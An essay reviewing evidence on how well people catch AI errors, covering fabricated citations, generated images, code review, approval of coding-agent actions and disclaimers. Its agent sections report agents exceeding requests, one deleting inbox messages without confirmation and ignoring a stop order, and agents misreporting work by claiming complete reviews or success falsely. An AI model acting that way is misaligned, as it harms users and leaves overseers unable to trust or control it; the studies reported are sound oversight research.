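Deloitte, unlike the newspapers, said that its staff had reviewed the AI output. The consulting firm had written a $290,000 report for the Australian government on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Near the end of the project, staff gave an AI tool their draft citations and a full list of sources, and asked it to complete and format the citations. They also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case.

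In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte wrote that it had trained the team to review all AI output against source materials. Review had "corrected some errors", but not all. Six weeks later, in a second letter, Deloitte's chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This suggests that reviewers skipped steps, whereas the first letter suggests that they checked the output but missed errors. The team had a list of its sources, so anyone comparing the finished citations with that list should have noticed the nonexistent book that appeared on five different pages.

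The client did not catch the errors either. Letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that it expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte. The department learned of the problem seven weeks after the date on the report, when a journalist contacted it after hearing from a welfare academic. It demanded that Deloitte repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

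One citation gave a wrong title for a real article. The journalist also objected that Deloitte had used the article to support a point about system design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare, and correcting the title would not fix that. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed what the firm called a "comprehensive independent review", and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected report in October 2025. The department had to replace that version too, in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

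Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings. If so, the errors cost money and damaged credibility but did not change the advice. Deloitte had an obvious interest in saying so, though nobody has shown that the false footnotes caused any welfare recipient to lose money.

### Endorsements are not checks

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026 with a foreword by Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and praise from prominent journalists. Wired had published an excerpt. The New York Times then found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it examined, according to *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the story. Rosenbaum took responsibility and said the errors were accidental.

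Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude, so anyone who read them had reason to check the quotations. But people who write forewords and endorsements seldom verify quotations, though readers may take a famous name on the cover as a sign that someone did. Many publishers leave fact-checking to the author, and Rosenbaum's publisher did not respond to the Times, so it is unclear whether anyone there checked the quotations.

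An editor reading only for sense would have missed some of these errors, which could be found only by opening the source or asking the person quoted. The philosopher Lee McIntyre said that half of a quotation attributed to him was not his wording, but that the ideas in it were "concordant with my work". Another quotation was genuine but came from a radio interview, not from the book that Rosenbaum cited. When the Times asked the journalist Kara Swisher about her quotation, she replied that she "never said that".

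### Invented references in peer-reviewed papers

Errors are easier to count reliably in scientific papers than in newspapers or books, because researchers can look up thousands of references automatically. GPTZero, which sells a tool for this, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It listed 100 invented references, which *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) traces to 53 papers. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Their software flagged 2,950 papers with suspicious references, and they confirmed 295 by hand.

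| Conferences | Papers scanned | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |

The NeurIPS figure is not directly comparable with the others because the methods differ. All the figures are probably too low. Sakai and colleagues, for example, mainly checked references to papers from language-processing conferences or the preprint site arXiv. The same kind of error has also appeared in other fields of computing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

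Three to five experts had reviewed each NeurIPS paper. The conference's board told Fortune (2026) that in 2025 "reviewers were instructed to flag hallucinations". They still missed a reference whose author was "Firstname Lastname". Most of the other fabricated references looked more convincing. By Ansari's classification, about a third included a working link or identifier that led to a different, real paper, so a reviewer who clicked it might look no further.

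The typical paper in Sakai and colleagues' sample cited 39 works, so checking every reference would take a reviewer about 40 minutes at a minute each. If four reviewers all did this, they would spend more than two and a half hours on the same task, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Nobody has established that NeurIPS reviewers thought this way, and they may have considered references the authors' responsibility.

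Spot checks would not help much, because 92% of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two invented references. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. If four reviewers each check five at random, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 41%. But if all four check the same five, perhaps the ones most important to the argument, the chance is still 12.5%.

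### How much peer review catches

These cases, like other published scandals, show that review can fail, but not how often, because errors that editors or reviewers remove never appear in print.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared biology papers before and after journal review. They took 2,241 preprints (drafts posted online before publication) containing references that matched no known work, and found the versions that journals later published. About 85% of the invented references remained, so authors, reviewers and journal staff together had removed about 15%.

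That figure leaves out papers that journals rejected. Suppose 1,000 submissions each contain one invented reference, and a journal rejects 600 of them and corrects 15% of the rest. The journal publishes 340 of the invented references and stops the other 66%, even if no reviewer noticed any in the rejected papers. Authors may then submit those papers to another journal, which makes the effect of review hard to calculate.

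Moderators at arXiv do not systematically audit reference lists, but they seem to stop some invented references anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was about 4.5 times as high in papers the moderators rejected as in papers they accepted. This is probably because papers with careless references tend to have other faults. An estimated 79% of the invented references still got through.

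Some evidence suggests that additional people help catch errors. Zhao and colleagues found far lower rates of invented references in papers by larger teams. Co-authors may catch each other's mistakes, though larger teams may also have more experienced members or use AI differently. In the image-search experiment described earlier, pairs of inspectors found more targets than people working alone. Relying on others can therefore reduce the benefit of a second reviewer without eliminating it.

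Earlier errors can also make later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works because other papers have cited them. A reviewer who searches for one of these titles gets a result and may take it as confirmation that the work exists. Ansari traced one invented reference in a NeurIPS paper to an earlier preprint with the same false entry.

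These studies mostly cover papers written in 2025 or before. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. They found that recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. Wholly invented references may therefore become less common, but writers could still cite real sources that do not support their claims. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more prevalent and harder to detect.

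### Errors in generated images

An AI-generated drawing of a heart may attach an artery to the wrong chamber or put a correctly spelled label on the wrong part. A map may misplace a border, a street scene may contain a nonsensical shop sign, and a photorealistic image may show a flood that never happened.

People often miss errors in generated images at a quick look because they can recognise the subject without examining the details. A drawing can look like a heart even if one vessel is in the wrong place. Viewers don't have to trace each vessel, whereas someone reading a text at least goes through it sentence by sentence.

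Editors can look up a cited book, but they often have no original to compare a generated image with. To check an anatomical drawing, a reviewer has to know the anatomy or compare each part with a reliable atlas. To check a supposed news photograph, an editor needs to know who took it and whether other evidence places the event at the claimed location. Searching the internet for copies doesn't establish whether the photograph is genuine, because a new photograph may produce no matches whether it is real or fake.

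In the best-known failure, a Frontiers journal published a paper on sperm stem cells in February 2024 with a drawing made in Midjourney, an image generator, as the authors had disclosed. The drawing showed a rat with impossibly large genitals and had labels such as "dissilced". Frontiers retracted the paper within days and said that one reviewer had raised concerns about the figures, but the authors had not responded. Another reviewer said that he had assessed only the science and that the figures were the publisher's responsibility.

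Most errors are less obvious than that rat, and noticing them takes knowledge of the subject. In *Art or Artifact* (2024), Temsah and colleagues had 33 health workers rate 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts by DALL-E 3, an image generator since overtaken by newer ones. They judged the anatomy wrong or invented in about four-fifths of their ratings. Nurses and interns viewed the pictures more favourably than heart specialists and senior doctors did. The participants' task was to judge accuracy, so the study doesn't measure how many errors they would have noticed while reviewing a whole article.

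Recognising that an image is generated is different from recognising that it is wrong. An editor who rejects every image that looks generated will reject some accurate diagrams and still miss a human illustrator's mistakes, such as an artery drawn in the wrong place. The distinction matters less for news photographs, because a generated picture presented as a record of an event is misleading even if every detail is plausible.

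The garbled labels on the rat drawing were a sign that software had made it and that it was wrong. Newer generators spell much better, so this warning sign is disappearing, but a correctly spelled label can still point to the wrong organ.

Software that advises reviewers about images could introduce errors. Scientific American describes a 2026 study in which people classified images with advice that was right only half the time. When they believed the advice came from AI, those who viewed AI more favourably did worse. The same article describes a simulated drone-warfare task in which people classified images as showing civilians or combatants, then received random feedback from a robot. Their first answers were mostly correct, but they changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed.

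## Whether programmers catch faults in generated code and agents' actions

Programmers can check generated code by running it, though code that passes its tests can still be faulty. Many programmers also use coding agents, which write code, run commands and change files on their own, so there are the agents' actions to review as well as the finished code.

### Reviewing a product and approving a step

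Product review means examining the finished code before using it. Step approval means answering a permission request before the agent takes an action such as deleting a folder or installing software. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits for agents in advance, planned tasks with them and watched them work.

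Reviewing finished code and approving an agent's steps catch different faults. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. An agent can also write a faulty calculation without taking any step that looks risky. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked.

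Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without examining their substance. People can rubber-stamp finished code or an agent's individual steps, but they are asked to approve steps far more often, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering so many requests.

Step approval also works only if the software waits for an answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and did not stop when she told it to.

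### Defects in code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished code. They gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python a coding agent and six short tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic tests, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the tests did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the tests before moving on, but the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

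Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result (39%). One of these defects was in code that added up a member's charges. It should have subtracted refunds, but it ignored them, as if they were cancelled charges. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
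| $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the third test exposes the defect. The first two give no evidence about refunds. Of the 12 people given code with this defect, nine fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect in code that was meant to merge overlapping class times but also merged classes when one started at the exact moment the other ended.

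In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond running the required tests. Most failures happened because the checks could not have revealed the defect. For 34 of the 43 defects that remained, people never produced evidence of the defect. In five cases they had the evidence on screen but did not recognise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Asking the agent to "check the code" often failed to produce evidence, because it let the software that had made the mistake choose what to check.

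Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference does not prove that spending longer would have helped, since some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code.

Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. They checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted. Feedback seems to have helped them, as it may have helped the puzzle-solvers.

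A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when they had done one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, and the 9% comes from just six people. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure. Chance probably explains part of the gap, unless one correct task makes people less careful than they were at the start.

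The tasks were short, nobody's product depended on them, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Catch rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, so a different set could have produced a very different average. But another experiment also found that programmers missed many faults. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge generated assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

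### How much generated code developers read

Developers may check their own projects more carefully than volunteers check an exercise. Two surveys published in November 2026 asked them what they do.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in 25 countries. Of these, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with it. Half also said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

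Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. No more than 13% of those with up to seven years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

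In the Bangladeshi survey, 99.1% of respondents had accepted generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This figure doesn't show how often that happened, since one bug among thousands of accepted changes would be enough to count. Respondents who said they read the code carefully also reported accepting faulty code less often, and the correlation was fairly strong (−0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1). However, respondents supplied both answers from memory, and those who think of themselves as careful might recall fewer mistakes.

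Developers who reviewed generated code carefully did not reliably take the same care with agents' actions. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of these approvals are harmless, since a familiar command on a test machine may need only a glance. But 21% of all the developers often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review.

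Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

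### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The surveys can't show how many dangerous actions people approve. Anthropic tried to measure this for its coding agent, Claude Code, and published the results in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

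Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command. An automated check, in which an AI model assesses each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It let through six that the testers had refused.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early on. Giving people fewer requests might therefore help without making them good at spotting danger.

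The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. A developer connected to a live customer database would probably check a command that deletes data more carefully. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers catch in their own systems.

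Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison. It was announcing that the automated check would replace step approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, which lets the agent work longer without interruption. In October it said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. The company chose the dangerous commands, the comparison and what to report, though its commercial interest does not make the numbers wrong.

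Anthropic's evidence from real use is more relevant but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users had mostly chosen their own settings, so those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of harm.

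Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious about the automated check, which had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent took a dangerous action that went beyond the user's instructions. The post called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Even when it changed the default, Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

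Yan found that people approving single actions performed much better. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, payments and similar chores. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated check, and some set standing rules for actions such as spending money or deleting files. Based on the published figures, people approving each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, the automated check blocked about 54%, and people with standing rules blocked about 40%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

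The standing rules did badly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked.

Several things could explain why Yan's participants blocked 60% and Anthropic's testers 13.6%. Yan described actions by their everyday consequences, and participants had just practised judging some examples. More than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The people and tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause, but it suggests that people can do better than 13.6% under some conditions.

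### Why people reject plans but approve permissions

Anthropic reports that in everyday use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that people approve actions without checking them. If five of every 1,000 requested actions were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected exactly those five would approve 99.5%. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. The 39% figure doesn't measure how often people catch faults, since they may reject a sound plan because they want something different or have just thought of a better idea.

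Still, the contrast suggests that developers don't simply agree to whatever an agent proposes. One likely reason for it is that a plan is easier to judge. A plan describes a goal and a method in ordinary language, and the developer knows what the task was, while a permission request often shows only a line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval systems and finds that plans and displays of changed lines give people the most information, while most requests in commercial products concern single commands and give much less. Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspect the changed lines in code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review.

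Reading a command carefully may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the agent's request for approval did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. In 80, people had let the agent act without asking. Some cases belong to both groups. Because all 290 reports describe failures, they can't show how often approval works.

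A plan also comes at a better time than a permission request, because the developer is already thinking about the task and can still change its direction easily. Permission requests interrupt people who want the agent to finish. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product that treats it as a sign of growing trust could reduce its requests for the wrong reason. Refusing a request also has a limited effect, because agents are designed to look for another way to do the task.

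Many users have stopped answering permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. A company could truthfully say that its coding agent asks for approval before risky actions, even though it doesn't do so in these sessions.

Reviewing an agent's plan can't replace the other checks, because the agent may depart from the plan or carry it out badly. A developer could approve a sensible plan for handling refunds and still receive code that doesn't handle them.

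### When the agent's own report is wrong

After a long task, an agent usually writes a summary of what it did. Developers who cannot read all the code may rely on this summary to decide what, if anything, to check, so the quality of their review can depend on its accuracy.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents on their work with records of that work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The agents' sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

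In one case from the same collection of logs, a user asked an agent to repair a program that could not find its database tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist. When the user restarted the program, the same errors came back, because the new code discarded every instruction to create a table. In another case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. The passing tests would have reassured anyone who checked only that part of the report.

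False reports matter most when they hide work that the agent skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files with planted defects, such as the code of a billing service. In 67.9% of 1,140 attempts, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though the researchers generously counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent misled the reader by either claiming the review was complete or not mentioning the unopened files.

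Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that reported their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but their readers would at least know that the remaining files still needed review. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates shouldn't be applied to everyday coding.

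Coding agents also misreport their work in everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time, even as the overall rate of problems fell. The study could count only problems that developers noticed and complained about, so it leaves out cases in which developers believed a false report.

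Reviewers with little time may do best to focus on claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents built or improved other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These are small numbers from one test, but they fit the other studies. An agent's admission that something is unfinished is probably reliable, but a claim such as "all tests pass" or "the fix is live" should be checked against the test results or the running program.

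## Whether warnings and disclaimers change what users do

Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tax form have no reviewer to check the answer. They also can't look at test results, as a programmer who doubts an agent's report can. Often their only safeguard is a notice that the answer may be wrong, which helps only if it leads them to check the answer themselves.

### From notice to action

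For a notice to prevent harm, a user normally has to see it, understand it, doubt the answer, check it, find the error and then act differently. The table follows 1,000 imaginary users who each get an AI answer that states the wrong dose of a medicine, with a notice below the answer.

| Step | Users remaining | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the wrong dose | 1,000 | |
| Sees the notice | 600 | They stop reading after the answer |
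| Understands it | 500 | They think it covers only unusual questions |
| Doubts this answer | 250 | The answer sounds right |
| Checks it | 100 | They are in a hurry |
| Finds the error | 60 | They ask the same chatbot again |
| Acts differently | 55 | They prefer the first answer |

With these invented figures, the notice protects at most 55 of the 1,000 users, or 5.5%. The benefit is smaller if some of those 55 would have checked the dose anyway. Larger type might get all 1,000 users to see the notice, but if the later shares stayed the same, it would protect only about 92 of them.

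Some users skip the middle steps and ignore the answer without checking it, which helps them only when the answer is wrong.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on several of these steps. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and reliance, and attempting a check from succeeding at it. Its table lists reliance as a focus of all 18 studies, verification of six and scepticism of only two, so when a warning fails in one of them, it is often unclear which step failed.

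Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning, so this conclusion rests on little evidence.

### General warnings

One of the three is *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. They could then change their diagnosis. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

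This is weak evidence that the warning does nothing. The students gave ChatGPT's advice about half as much weight as people gave advice in earlier research, so the warning had little room to reduce their reliance. The puzzle-solvers described earlier, who accepted 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, would have been a better group to test it on. The estimate is also imprecise, since its 95% confidence interval is consistent with the warning cutting the share of changed diagnoses to about 8% or raising it to about 32%.

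The researchers also made every case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses. Switching was therefore not clearly a mistake, so the trial measured how readily students took advice rather than how often they accepted errors. The warning may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

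Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same notice on a misleading article. In their first experiment, with 603 American adults, some participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT arguing for "trickle-down" economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Adding ChatGPT's notice after the article did not significantly change their trust in AI or how much the article influenced their views. A 174-word explanation of why AI makes mistakes, shown before the article, reduced trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

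A second experiment found that debunking, or correcting misinformation after people have read it, did reduce its influence. But someone has to find the error first, and a company that posts a standard notice under every answer has not done so.

The third study, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), had a more encouraging result. It gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. Another group saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a third saw an argument without the final answer.

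The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the reasoning questions after initially choosing a different one. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, so a higher number means people were better at telling good advice from bad.

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
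| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance on at least one task, but only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad), and only on the reasoning questions. On the jars, the disclaimer made people move less towards the model's estimate but did not make them significantly better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

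The exception may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times, once for each of three changes on the reasoning questions and three times for each change on the jar task, using three definitions of reliance. Only this result was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.04). None of the changes significantly improved people's final scores on either task.

Bo and colleagues had also asked participants not to use outside sources, so nobody could look anything up as the disclaimer suggested. If the disclaimer helped, it was by making people think again. Ordinary users can look things up, but they may not have thought about the question before they see the chatbot's answer. The medical students and Bo's participants had committed to an answer first, which probably made them harder to mislead.

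In *But it sounded confident*, people judged answers from medical chatbots. Disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently associated with people saying they would seek a second opinion. In a scenario about a rash, which people considered low-risk, the disclaimer did not make them more willing to seek one. Some participants still asked for clearer statements of the chatbot's limits and stronger advice to see a doctor in serious cases.

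None of these studies rules out a small benefit. A notice is easy to display, so even a small effect could justify it, provided it doesn't discourage people from using good answers or replace a stronger safeguard. Spearing and colleagues cite evidence of the first risk from experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true.

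### Warnings that name a weakness

A warning can also identify tasks that a system often gets wrong. Scientific American describes a study in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who received the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check ChatGPT's work on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

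Both warnings were specific, so being specific was not enough. Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, perhaps because people expect computers to be good at it. Others said they checked less because of the time limit, which the researchers set to imitate real deadlines. The reported result also covers only how often students checked, not how many errors they found.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people more precise warnings. Their 225 participants identified fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images, or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw suggestions from a simulated AI, and some saw both the suggestions and a description of any AI weakness relevant to the item, such as confusing two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time.

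In this study, people with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. Blanchard and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as showing improvements in all three tasks. People with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's suggestions without descriptions in any of the tasks. With only 25 people per group in each task, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

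The descriptions helped people with the woodpeckers. Participants could tell the two species apart when they looked for themselves, but many went along with the AI unless they knew it was unreliable there. The description did not significantly improve their accuracy on reviews with many exclamation marks. The AI was right about only 20% of those reviews, so people could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer. A warning that an answer is probably wrong is of limited use to people who cannot work out the right one or don't realise they can reverse the AI's answer.

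On items without a warning, where the AI was right 95% of the time, people in the AI-assisted groups also did better than people working alone. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that knowing where the AI fails made people more willing to rely on it elsewhere. A general notice can't do this because it gives the same warning about every answer.

A warning can also make people trust a chatbot less without changing what they decide. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners saying that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust in it slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not significantly reduce people's belief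 that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship.

The difference between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The two explicit banners appeared to reduce people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but the confidence intervals include reductions of about 0.2, so the true effect could be as large as the effect on trust. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test factual errors and say it is an open question whether warnings about hallucinations have similar limits. The limits may differ because people can look up an invented fact but not who was at fault in an argument with a friend.

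### Whether users can do the check

A disclaimer usually asks users to verify the answer or consult a professional. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a survey of students in which 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer said they had become better at judging its accuracy.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well members of the public make medical decisions with a chatbot, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models that newer ones have overtaken. A control group used any other method they liked, such as an internet search.

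| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

The study suggests that a disclaimer would be hard to follow, though it did not test one. The chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, but people often failed to adopt it. They had trouble recognising which parts of an answer were correct, and they would need the same skill to reject the incorrect parts. More than half of the control group's answers did not name a relevant condition, even though the group used the kinds of sources that a cautious chatbot user would check against. A user who checks an answer this way could therefore miss an error or abandon a correct answer.

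Users also left out important details. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes two participants with the same scenario. One told the chatbot about "the worst headache I've ever had", and it told them to go to the emergency room. The other did not use those words, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home, although the condition was life-threatening. A notice to check important information would not have told the second person which detail was missing.

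OpenAI told Riddle that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, so today's users could do much better than Bean's participants. But improving the models doesn't make users better at checking for the errors that remain.

Consulting a professional avoids some of these problems, but not everyone can do it. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. They may be unable to follow a notice that says "ask your doctor". Robert Wachter, a doctor quoted by Riddle, considers advice from these tools "substantially better than nothing". If he is right, a notice that persuades these people to ignore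 a correct answer could harm them.

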